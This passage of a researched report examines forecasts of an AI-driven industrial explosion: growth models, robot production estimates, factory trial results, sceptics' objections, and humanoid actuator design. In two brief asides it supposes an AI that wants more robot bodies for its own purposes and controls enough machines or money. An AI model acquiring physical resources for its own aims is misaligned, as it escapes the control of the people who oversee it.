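Longer hours help some of those industries far more than others. Construction crews average 40 hours a week and mines 46, while power stations and other utilities already run for about 140. Construction therefore has the most to gain, provided that robots can work through the night and concrete does not delay them. Running machines longer may also wear them out sooner, but the official data assume that they wear at the same rate however much they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower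 at emergency use and 9 points lower with plants running every hour. Neither reduction is large enough to change the overall conclusion.

The American result is typical of rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser data with only 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures look unreliable, growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average is 0.54, the same as the American figure from these data. The calculation does not cover China, which installs most of the world's industrial robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that economies using more labour and less machinery could grow faster once robots supplied the labour, but Binder found no tables for developing countries detailed enough to test this.

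### Robots are a small part of the total

The mix of industries that grows fastest looks very different from today's economy.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
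| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres for AI | – | 0.5% |

Robot making would take up only 1.4% of output, a smaller share than American car making has now. The six industries at the top of the table would grow from about a tenth of the economy to more than 60%. These shares use today's prices, which such a change would alter. On this path, an AI that wanted more bodies would have to wait mainly for machine tools, steel, buildings and power stations. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also calculates the effect of free energy, using a version of the model without offices and other things that only human workers need. The maximum growth rate rises from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and then capital goods such as machine tools and steel become the limit.

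Expensive robots could still slow growth. Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate, but his table shows the rate falling by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year at emergency use. UBTECH currently earns roughly $110,000 in revenue per full-size humanoid, which is closer to his central case than to his pessimistic one. Robots that wore out within a month would also slow growth.

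### Mining costs, delays and consumption

The rates so far assume that raw materials stay as easy to extract as they are now, that new factories start work at once, and that nobody consumes anything. Binder relaxes these assumptions one by one. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Growth rate per year | Current plant use | Emergency use | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 robots | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
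| Mines and fuel supply need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays before new capital starts work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting all its output doubles in about 1.2 years at emergency use, with delays averaging one month for equipment and six months for buildings. When people consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years.

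To decide how much people would consume, he uses a standard model of saving named after the economist Frank Ramsey. In this model people weigh consumption now against more consumption later, and the economy grows at the rate

*g* = (*λ* − *ρ*) / *η*

where *λ* is the maximum growth rate. The discount rate *ρ* measures impatience, including any fear that disaster will wipe out the gains. The last term, *η*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The row in the table fits *ρ* = 0.10 and *η* = 1.5. At emergency use, for example, (0.59 − 0.10) / 1.5 gives 0.33, and rounding explains the small difference from 0.32.

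Other reasonable values give different answers. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common choice for *η* was 1. Using that value would raise growth at emergency use to 0.49 a year and shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years.

The Ramsey figure also assumes that people save much more than they do now. To grow at 0.32 a year when the maximum is 0.59, an economy must reinvest about 54% of its output after replacing worn capital. If it reinvested one-fifth, as economies do today, doubling would again take about six years. Binder answers that competition would push saving up. Suppose two countries start at the same size, each with a maximum growth rate of 0.80 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. A country worried about its rival's army would find that hard to ignore, so six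 years seems too long if countries compete openly. It might be about right if governments agreed to limit growth.

### Getting there from today's economy

A fast-growing sector can take years to change the size of the whole economy. Go back to the economy with 160 machines, ignore wear, and suppose that 144 of the machines make consumer goods that people refuse to give up. Only 16 are left to make machines and steel. They multiply at 0.625 a year, so after *t* years the economy has

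144 + 16e^(0.625*t*)

machines. It reaches 320 after 3.8 years, 640 after another 1.7, and 1,280 after another 1.3. The growing sector doubles every 1.1 years throughout, but at first it is too small for this to show in the total.

Binder's transition work begins with a similar model, in which the automated sector starts from nothing and the existing economy feeds it. Let *K* be the sector's capital, *Y* the yearly output of the existing economy and *s* the share of that output that investors put into the new sector. Then

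d*K*/d*t* = *λK* + *sY*

and, starting from zero,

*K* = (*sY*/*λ*)(e^(*λt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old one. If the new sector needs *κ* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, this happens after

*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(1 + *κλ*/*s*)

Americans invest about 13% of GDP in private physical capital, which is a rough upper limit on *s*. With *s* at that limit, *λ* at 0.6 a year and *κ* at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, it takes 12.5 years. (Binder's rounded figures are about five and twelve.) Making the seed 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only eight years because the seed's size appears inside the logarithm. The smaller seed is about $30 billion a year, which one very large company could afford.

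A value of 3 for *κ* is probably too high. A sector that grows by 60% a year out of its own production can have at most about $1.70 of capital per dollar of yearly output. With *κ* at 1.7, the first doubling for the larger seed comes sooner, at 3.6 years.

Binder's main transition model follows 71 industries and has no separate automated sector. A planner chooses at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and which new capital to build, while people continue to consume as much as they do today. The planner's ultimate goal hardly matters. If it were a large stock of shoes in fifteen years, the best plan would still be to spend most of that time building more machinery, then switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this result a turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip saves time by going out of the way to reach a fast road. *Von Neumann's growth model* explains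 that the best paths in such theorems nearly coincide with the path of maximum growth.

Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything else needs energy. Utilities are also the slowest of the essential industries to expand. Machinery and primary metals together make up less than 2% of American output, so the planner can double them within months by redirecting resources from elsewhere. Electricity generation is already a big industry and needs a lot of capital for each unit of output, so it can expand only after the machine builders and metalworks have grown.

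The table gives results at emergency plant use with $30,000 robots.

| Maximum share of output invested | Delay before new capital works | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years more |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years more |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years more |
| 30% | none | 3.8 years | 2.8 years more |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years more |
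| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

Binder estimates that the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two. Under the combinations of saving and delay he finds most plausible, the first takes four to five years. The second is faster because by then the economy has built most of the machinery and metals capacity it lacked at the start. Longer working hours speed up the transition a great deal. With no delays and consumption fixed at today's level, the first doubling takes 4.3 years at current plant use and 2.4 years at emergency use. Investing more than about 70% of output gains nothing, because machine builders can't expand fast enough to use the money.

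Scrapping and reusing existing capital doesn't save much time either. When Binder lets the planner take apart surplus buildings and equipment, the first doubling of energy output comes only a few months sooner, even if an unrealistically large part of the material is recoverable. Most existing capital is used to make things people need, and much of the surplus is housing. This doesn't refute the case for converting car plants, which was about robots and not the whole economy. But the fastest-growing mix also contains more than three times today's share of motor vehicles, so those plants would be needed to make vehicles too.

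### The robot population

In Binder's transition model, if plants run at emergency levels, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. In the long run, the number doubles about once a year. If it doubled every year from year four, it would pass a billion between the ninth and tenth years.

Denain and Rivière reach similar numbers for the early years using a different method. Their central range is 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a demand shock. If production kept growing at the same pace for a fourth year, factories would have built 13 to 28 million humanoids in total, and Binder's 20 million is near the middle of that range.

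The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two estimates make different assumptions. Denain and Rivière count humanoids that human workers build in new factories while gearbox makers struggle to keep up. Binder counts general-purpose robot bodies in an economy where machines can do every job from the first day. His model has no separate gearbox industry and, in its simplest form, no delay for building the first robot factories. If robots building robots made a big difference within four years, his total should be well above theirs. It isn't, which fits Denain and Rivière's expectation of a delayed effect. The large difference comes later, when hundreds of millions of robots require an economy that has grown several times larger.

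### How far to trust the tables

Fixing the recipes at 2017's probably underestimates the maximum growth rate. American companies chose those recipes when workers were expensive and capital was cheap, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a rate of between 1 and 2 a year if the automated economy could choose again from existing and older recipes. The advantage of the fixed recipes is that factories have used them, so nobody has to guess whether they work.

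The recipe for robots is an exception, because no such industry existed in 2017. Binder models it as a blend of machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%), with the capital needs of a car factory. Car factories do little of the precision machining that robot joints need, but this matters less here than it did for converting car plants, because robots are a small part of output. Even if robot factories needed several times as much capital, the maximum growth rate would fall only moderately.

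The tables list production recipes for 398 industries but record capital for only about 70 broader ones, so Binder assumes that every kind of factory within a broad industry needs the same capital per dollar of output. This averaging could hide a more serious problem. With free labour and current plant use, the American growth rate rises from 0.54 with 45 industries to 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398, so coarse data do not in themselves make the estimate too high. The rate rises because finer detail lets the fast-growing mix avoid more of what it doesn't need.

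The model is more likely to miss a shortage during the transition to maximum growth. Once the economy is on the maximum-growth path, it has every good in the right proportion by definition, so nothing can run short. Today's economy may have far too little of some specialized machine, but the model would not show this because it groups goods into 71 categories and treats all machines in a category as substitutes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that robots, chips and other complex products, which depend on long supply chains, could hold growth back more than energy does.

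Trade raises a similar problem. Binder's calculation of the maximum rate treats the United States as a closed economy, and his transition model holds net exports at their present level while all additional production happens at home. This is right for the world as a whole, but for one country it assumes that American industry can make the goods it now imports, using the mix of inputs recorded in the US tables. The United States installed about a ninth as many industrial robots as China in 2025, so a purely American build-out would start with a serious disadvantage that the model leaves out.

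Binder's most generous assumption is a planner that knows every recipe, foresees every shortage and never builds the wrong plant. Wartime planners in the United States had great power over industry and still mishandled synthetic rubber. A very capable AI might come closer to Binder's planner than any ministry or market has. If ordinary companies ran the expansion, four years would be a best case for the first doubling of energy output.

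However, an economy close to full automation would probably have already begun shifting towards robots, chips and power stations, which would shorten the transition. The model leaves out both effects, and it is hard to say which would be larger.

The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if machines did no research. But all of these results depend on having machines that can do the work. Binder discussed his calculation on a podcast episode, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). A reader who reposted the episode thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was, which seems fair. Binder argues that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he allows that they may be right.

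## The view that usefulness, demand and institutions will keep growth slow

The faster forecasts assume machines that can do nearly all physical work. Sceptics answer that robots are still far from being able to do this, and that few customers have a use for the robots now on sale. They add that any work left to people would hold back everything else, and that companies and governments take years to change how they operate. These claims are separate, so someone could accept that robots will become very capable and still expect slow growth because of the other three.

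### Robots cannot yet do most of the work

Rivière and Denain, the two Epoch AI researchers who forecast robot production, have also reviewed what robots can do. *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) covers only robots that perceive and decide for themselves, which excludes most industrial arms because they follow a script. Of the five industrial tasks it assessed, robots did one commercially.

| Task | Evidence by February 2026 | Rating |
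|---|---|---|
| Picking up items of varying weight and fragility | Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed | In commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | A Figure humanoid worked for an hour with about 95% accuracy, four times slower than a person | Validated in the laboratory |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Robots have plugged in connectors that are easy to reach, in one experiment at 27 seconds each | Significant limits in the laboratory |
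| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Robots are three to five times slower than people and often unreliable | Significant limits in the laboratory |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | Early research |

The bottom three tasks are the most like building a robot, which has many cables, small parts and screws. The battery maker CATL reports better results, with humanoids that plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability. But most demonstrations used robots trained for one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain consider robots' failure to cope with new objects and places the main obstacle.

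They worry less about speed. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task, but can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours only partly make up for the slower pace. In a day, a robot that takes three times as long would do 83% as much work as a person on an eight-hour shift, and one that takes ten times as long would do 25%.

Factory trials offer newer evidence. The longest trial with detailed figures was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a Figure 02 humanoid placed sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW's own account, Torka's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. BMW describes ten-hour weekday shifts over ten months, which would total nearly 2,200 hours.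 The robot worked for less than 60% of that time, perhaps because full shifts began partway through the trial. BMW gave no error rate.

Other trials were shorter but published success rates. The British company Humanoid tested a wheeled robot on handling car parts. According to Euronews (2026), it moved 83 items an hour with 97% reliability and ran for one hour without interruption. At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, another of the company's robots moved 60 containers an hour, with success rates above 90%. GamesBeat's *Humanoid and Siemens complete test of humanoid robots in factory logistics* reports that the robot was available for more than eight hours and worked on its own for more than 30 minutes at a stretch. The trial lasted two weeks. The companies gave no timetable for a commercial rollout (The Next Web, 2026).

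At Xiaomi's car plant in China, a humanoid robot fitted nuts for three hours without help, taking 76 seconds per cycle and succeeding 90.2% of the time. By July 2026 its success rate had reached 98%, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* reports that this is one percentage point below the rate for human workers, but that Xiaomi did not disclose the new cycle time or how much help the robot needed.

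A factory manager would want to know how often somebody has to step in. If every failed attempt counts as a failure, then on average

time between failures = time per task / (1 − success rate)

| Trial | Time per task | Success rate | Time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens containers | 60 seconds | above 90% | at least 10 minutes |
| Xiaomi nuts, first result | 76 seconds | 90.2% | 13 minutes |
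| Humanoid's car parts | 43 seconds | 97% | 24 minutes |
| Xiaomi nuts, July 2026 | 76 seconds, if unchanged | 98% | 63 minutes |
| Xiaomi's human workers | 76 seconds, if the same | 99% | 2.1 hours |

Some of these failures matter much more than others. A robot that drops a part and picks it up again loses a few seconds, while one that jams the line stops everyone's work.

The best results come from electronics factories. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports a trial in which a G2 robot from PIABOT Robotics completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. That is good evidence that the robot's error rate is below about one in 760 tasks, or one every 2.7 hours. In June 2026, eight AgiBot robots loaded and unloaded a tablet production line in Nanchang around the clock for six days, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid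 robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that they ran for 140 continuous hours with a 99.9% success rate. If each task took as long as in the PIABOT trial, that success rate would mean one failure every 3.5 hours.

Robots have also worked faster than people in at least one job. Xinhua reports that on a line making seat-belt parts, a G2 tapped a hole in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker.

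Soft materials are much harder. Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, says its robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, for one type of product and fabric. But its chief executive told 潮新闻 in June that the robots worked at only 20–30% of a person's efficiency (*人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026). The reporter watched one take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. When the same reporter went to the carmaker Zeekr's factory, engineers had taken all the humanoids back to the laboratory for adjustment.

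These speeds are far below those assumed in the forecasts of rapid growth. Davidson and Hadshar's figure of $240,000 of work a year assumes a robot twice as fast as a person. At a quarter of a person's speed, the robot would produce $30,000 of work a year, and if it cost $100,000 it would take more than three years to pay for itself instead of five months. Aitu estimates a payback time of 18 months. Even working around the clock, a robot at a quarter of human speed would do only three-quarters of one worker's job, so to pay for itself in 18 months it could cost little more than a year of that worker's wages.

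Companies have therefore shown that robots can do single, repetitive jobs for a shift or several days. Much larger deployments are still plans. According to 潮新闻, the carmaker BYD intends to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories in 2026, and the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has agreed an order for 2,000. BYD's plan alone is about five times the number that factories and warehouses worldwide received in the first half of the year. Agility has taken more than $300 million of orders for its next humanoid, IIoT World reports, but its current model has worked only about 65,000 hours at customers' sites, roughly what 32 full-time employees work in a year.

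Robots already help build robots at UBTECH's Liuzhou plant, but the humanoids there only move materials. Fixed arms drive the screws, so the plant can automate assembly without giving humanoids the delicate jobs.

Binder makes a similar point in reply to sceptics. Factory work requires dexterity because people designed every process for workers with hands, but engineers can mount a tool directly on a robot arm. Binder also argues that poor control, rather than poor hardware, has held robots back. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with prostheses that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. An AI as skilled as these people should also be able to work through crude machines, and Binder thinks that an AI able to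 do every remote job would have that skill.

This is a good reason not to project today's error rates far into the future. A better AI model could improve every robot at once, unlike better gearboxes, which would reach only new machines. But this argument does not address robots wearing out, or show that a remotely operated machine can work as fast as a person.

The rate of improvement also favours the reply. Xiaomi cut its failure rate from 9.8% to 2% in four months. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence met a set of household challenges within months, and the challenges' designer says in *Scientific American*'s *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that useful home robots now seem at least six years away, instead of at least 15. But Rivière and Denain put those robots' average success rate on the challenges at about 52%, and the designer warns that they could fail on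 a different table under different lighting. Xiaomi's four months of work improved one job at one workstation. If every new job took as long, engineers' time would limit how many robots could be useful, however many the factories built.

### Makers are building ahead of demand

*DIGITIMES* headlined a report on China's humanoid makers with the claim that mass production was outrunning proven demand. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that the industry has shown it can build robots at scale and now has to show that they work reliably and cheaply enough to justify that scale. Fewer than a fifth of recent shipments went to factories and warehouses. Some demand comes from governments. Xinhua describes a Chinese state programme to train humanoids in real workplaces, which aims to build the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026.

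There may be less work for capable robots than their makers hope. Rivière and Denain describe one view of manufacturing in which specialized machines already do most of the repetitive work and people do the thinking, so only a few jobs require manual skill. More dexterous robots would then help the industry but not transform it. They also give the opposing view, that cheaper and more adaptable robots could be used in small factories that can't afford a custom production line.

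Labour shortages support the more hopeful view. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, told Xinhua that far more garment workers leave the trade each year than robots replace. Aitu says the industry employs more than 100 million people worldwide. Replacing 1% of them with one robot each would take more humanoids than IDC expects the world to buy in 2030. But Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 testing robots in individual processes, and to begin using them across several coordinated tasks between 2028 and 2030. Demand would then surge later than Denain and Rivière assume, which is at the end of 2027.

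A deeper objection is that even if robots could build anything, there would be no reason to keep doubling their number once people had all the cars, houses and furniture they wanted.

Binder answers that the limit is far off, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make a similar argument about individual countries. In most of them, raising the average standard of living to that of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times, even without any new kind of product.

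But a tenfold increase takes only 3.3 doublings. If total output followed Binder's estimates for energy, with a first doubling in four years, a second in two and about one year for each after that, it would grow tenfold in a little over seven years. Consumers' wants could therefore support a very large expansion, but not growth that continued for decades.

After that, Binder's case depends on rivalry to keep companies and countries reinvesting. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, which a government could use to make weapons. This argument is more convincing for countries than for companies. A company that builds more machine tools eventually needs customers for what they make, while a government that fears its neighbour wants the output itself. An AI that wanted more robot bodies for its own purposes would not need outside customers either,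 provided it controlled enough machines or money.

Early in the boom, there could be too little capacity rather than the overcapacity people usually worry about. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Underused factories would increase production, and more people might work in them for a while. A glut of humanoids in 2026 would then be weak evidence about demand for robots that could do most jobs.

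### Tasks left to people hold back the rest

In a 2018 paper that Erdil and Besiroglu summarize, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. They show that AI could raise growth enormously, especially if it automated research, but that growth could also stay limited even with nearly everything automated, because of Baumol effects. When machines make some things very cheaply, spending shifts towards whatever machines can't improve, and slow progress there limits growth in the whole economy.

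Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple model to estimate how tight the limit would be. Output depends on the work that goes into many tasks:

output = *A* × (average of *I*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*)

where *I* is the amount of work on each task and *A* is productivity. The number *ρ* describes how well tasks can stand in for one another. It is negative here, which means that tasks depend on each other, and the more negative it is, the less an abundance of one makes up for a shortage of another.

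Suppose that machines can supply unlimited work on every task except a share *f* that still needs people. Output can then rise by at most a factor of

*m* × *f*^(1/*ρ*)

where *m* is the factor by which human work on the remaining tasks increases. If everyone moves into those tasks, *m* is 1/*f*. Erdil and Besiroglu assume this, and find that with a tenth of tasks left to people and *ρ* = −1, output could rise 100-fold.

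Binder replies that production could still grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to people, which corresponds to *f* = 1/20. The model gives a 20-fold increase when production needs every task in fixed proportions, so the figure is cautious in that respect. But it depends entirely on people changing jobs, as the table shows.

| How tasks combine | Nobody moves | A quarter of displaced workers move | Everyone moves |
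|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | no growth | 5.75 times | 20 times |
| *ρ* = −2 | 4.5 times | 26 times | 89 times |
| *ρ* = −1 | 20 times | 115 times | 400 times |

Even the middle column is generous, because it spreads the new workers evenly over the missing tasks, even those that need rare skills.

However, 20-fold growth would take more than eight years on Binder's own schedule, which is long enough for people to learn most trades. Wages would rise steeply in jobs that were short of workers, and an AI could coach beginners through unfamiliar work. Binder's argument fails mainly if some essential task needs people who are both rare and slow to train, and AI makes no progress on that task in the meantime.

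How easily tasks can replace one another is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for the American economy that imply a *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.14, and they consider values below −2 unlikely. But those estimates measure how easily companies substitute equipment for workers in general, which is a poor guide to whether a factory can manage without one particular step. Assuming unlimited machine work is also optimistic. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, even full automation could raise output no more than tenfold.

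They do describe a combination that could keep growth below 30% a year (a doubling every 2.6 years), their threshold for "explosive". If a quarter of tasks still needed people and *ρ* were −2, the formula gives a maximum eightfold rise, which would be 23% a year if spread over ten years. They think a quarter is a large share, but say it could happen if AI systems were so unreliable that people had to keep making the important decisions.

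Another version of the argument is that full automation may take a long time because some tasks may need far more computing power or data than others. Erdil and Besiroglu give general-purpose robotics as a plausible example, and they find this objection among the more compelling. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year. For growth to average at least 30%, automation would have to take no more than 35 years. They consider delays of 30 to 40 years to be about the slowest plausible case, so the objection could narrowly succeed.

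Even then, growth would be uneven. When tasks depend on each other, automating the first half raises output only a little, because the other half still limits production. Automating the last few tasks removes the remaining limits, and output rises very quickly. Decades of modest growth would therefore be consistent with either a permanent limit or a late surge.

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth is by the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, who put it at about 1% of American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that such a figure is essentially based on AI keeping its 2023 abilities for ten years. The objection is fair if the estimate is meant to cover robots that can do most manual work. As a forecast for a decade without such robots, the estimate doesn't conflict with Binder's calculation, which begins only after they arrive. It could still be too low, given how much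 AI has improved since 2023.

### Institutions change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive gradually. They argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on the speed of human and organizational change than on progress in AI. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials would still take years.

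Allowing a new robot to work beside people is a slow process, the nearest equivalent to a clinical trial for a drug. Xinhua reports that a lack of common safety standards and interfaces makes humanoids more expensive to install. Amazon avoids part of the problem by keeping people out of the area where its Vulcan robot works, which is practical in a warehouse but not on most building sites. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety concerns delay the use of AI in some fields until decades after its invention. Self-driving cars were slow to reach the public even without a ban. The designer interviewed by *Scientific American* recalled that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but an ordinary customer could not buy a ride until 2024.

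BMW's procedure is one example of how a large manufacturer decides whether to use a robot. The company assesses the robot on paper, tests it in a laboratory on real BMW tasks, tries it briefly in a factory and only then begins a pilot. Hexagon, a Swedish technology company, presented its humanoid AEON in June 2025. BMW first tried it at the Leipzig plant that December, scheduled another test for April 2026 and planned to start the pilot that summer. This schedule put about a year between the robot's first public showing and the pilot, even with a willing customer and no new law to satisfy. However, BMW reported that the move from laboratory to production in Spartanburg went faster than expected, and the work there on computer systems and safety should make the next robot easier to introduce.

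Governments have also begun to restrict trade in robots. The US Federal Communications Commission must authorize most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026, it added foreign-made mobile robots to its list of security risks, so new models of foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds can no longer receive authorization unless the Department of War grants an exemption (FCC, 2026). One stated reason is that hostile actors could take control of the robots remotely. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China.

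The FCC's rule could slow American companies considerably, since Chinese makers supply nearly all the world's humanoids. But companies can still import and sell models the FCC has already authorized, and the rule covers mobile robots, not the fixed arms that do most factory work. It also doesn't slow China, and it may encourage investors to build robot factories in the United States.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation in general is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Governments could restrict the training of AI systems, forbid AI to do certain jobs without supervision, or make companies so afraid of liability that they keep people in charge. But these rules would keep growth at historical rates only if they held almost everywhere for decades, even as the technology became cheaper and the reward for breaking them grew. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to nuclear arms control, which has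 slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it.

Their historical example is Britain's bans on exporting the machinery of the Industrial Revolution and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers still often took machines, blueprints and workers out of the country from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The case shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from crossing borders. It is less useful for judging whether a country can restrict a technology at home, where officials can inspect a factory and close it.

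Binder accepts that regulation and slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but denies that they would prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring state. If the United States refused them, China would gain a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would have to stop every other country from acquiring the robots, and the temptation to acquire them would never go away. Binder also thinks that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, because an employer could just give them a job. But Binder's evidence for fast adoption comes from software, which, unlike robots, needs no physical installation, safety cages or spare parts.

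In an economy that doubled every year, a five-year delay would leave 1/32 as many robots on any later date and give governments five more years to decide who should control them. Binder, though, calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty over whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

The prediction that some country would always say yes also assumes that the country could build the robots. A small state that welcomed them would still have to import machine tools, chips and precision gearboxes. If only a few countries made one of those goods, they could slow everyone else by refusing to sell it. A few supplier countries could agree to do this much more easily than all the world's governments could agree on a restriction.

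Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. By that estimate, the sceptics could well be right, but it is hard to be confident that robot production will keep growing at about its present rate for the rest of the century.

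## Which parts would run short first

If customers suddenly wanted millions of robots, the scarce parts would be in the joints. Most of a robot's parts are already plentiful. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, 31 billion of the tiny chip-like sensors that detect motion and pressure, and tens of billions of bearings. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras.

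The joints are also the most expensive part of a humanoid. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, a humanoid's parts typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000 in total, and actuators, which move the joints, account for 40–60% of that. Sensors account for 10–20%, computers and controls for 10–15%, and the frame and the battery for 5–10% each. Computer and battery makers can draw on the huge electric-car and electronics industries, but few suppliers are ready to make robot actuators in large numbers.

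### How a joint works

In a typical actuator, a controller sends current through the coils of a motor. The coils' magnetic field pulls on permanent magnets on the motor's rotor and makes it spin. A small motor spins fast but weakly, so a reducer slows the rotation and strengthens it. An encoder measures the angle of the joint, and the controller uses the reading to correct the current, often a thousand or more times a second. The reducer's effect follows from its gear ratio:

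joint speed = motor speed / gear ratio

joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

For a given motor, a higher gear ratio gives an actuator more torque, or turning force, but a lower top speed. *X2-N* (2026), which describes a humanoid with both wheels and legs, lists two actuators whose motors both spin at up to 4,680 revolutions per minute. One has a gear ratio of 36, a peak torque of 20 newton-metres and a top speed of 130 revolutions per minute. The other has a ratio of 72, a peak torque of 40 newton-metres and a top speed of 65 revolutions per minute.

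A very high gear ratio would let a tiny motor lift a heavy leg, but it would also make the joint hard for an outside force to move. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) explains that walking robots need joints that give way when pushed, a property called backdrivability. Arms bolted to a factory floor have different requirements, so humanoid makers can't simply buy standard industrial joints.

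Three kinds of reducer are common. In a *planetary* reducer, the motor turns a small central gear. Several gears around it roll along the inside of a toothed ring, and the frame that holds them turns more slowly than the motor. *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025) gives a typical gear ratio of 5 to 15 for backdrivable legged robots. Planetary gears lose little energy to friction, so a robot can estimate the force on the joint from the motor's current, without a torque sensor.

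In a *cycloidal* reducer, the motor turns an off-centre shaft that makes a lobed disc wobble around a ring of pins. Each motor turn rotates the disc by only about one lobe. *Cycloidal Quasi-Direct Drive Actuator Designs with Learning-based Torque Estimation for Legged Robotics* (2024) reports that cycloidal gears withstand heavy loads and frequent impacts, but that the off-centre motion causes vibration and uneven torque.

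In a *strain wave* reducer, or harmonic drive, an oval plug turns inside a thin metal cup, bending it so that its outer teeth press into a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the motor must turn 100 times to turn the cup once. This gives a high reduction ratio in a small space with almost no play between the teeth, which suits wrists and elbows. But Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* that the cup suffers fatigue under continuous heavy loads.

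Strain wave reducers also waste energy. DIGITIMES's *Humanoid robot mass production hits a thermal wall* reports that the gearbox maker Khgears puts their efficiency below 80%, compared with nearly 95% for its own new gearbox. If both figures are right, the strain wave reducer turns about four times as much of the motor's power into heat, inside a cramped joint where heat escapes slowly. Friction in the reducer also makes it hard to estimate the force on the joint from measurements at the motor, so robots with these reducers usually need torque sensors.

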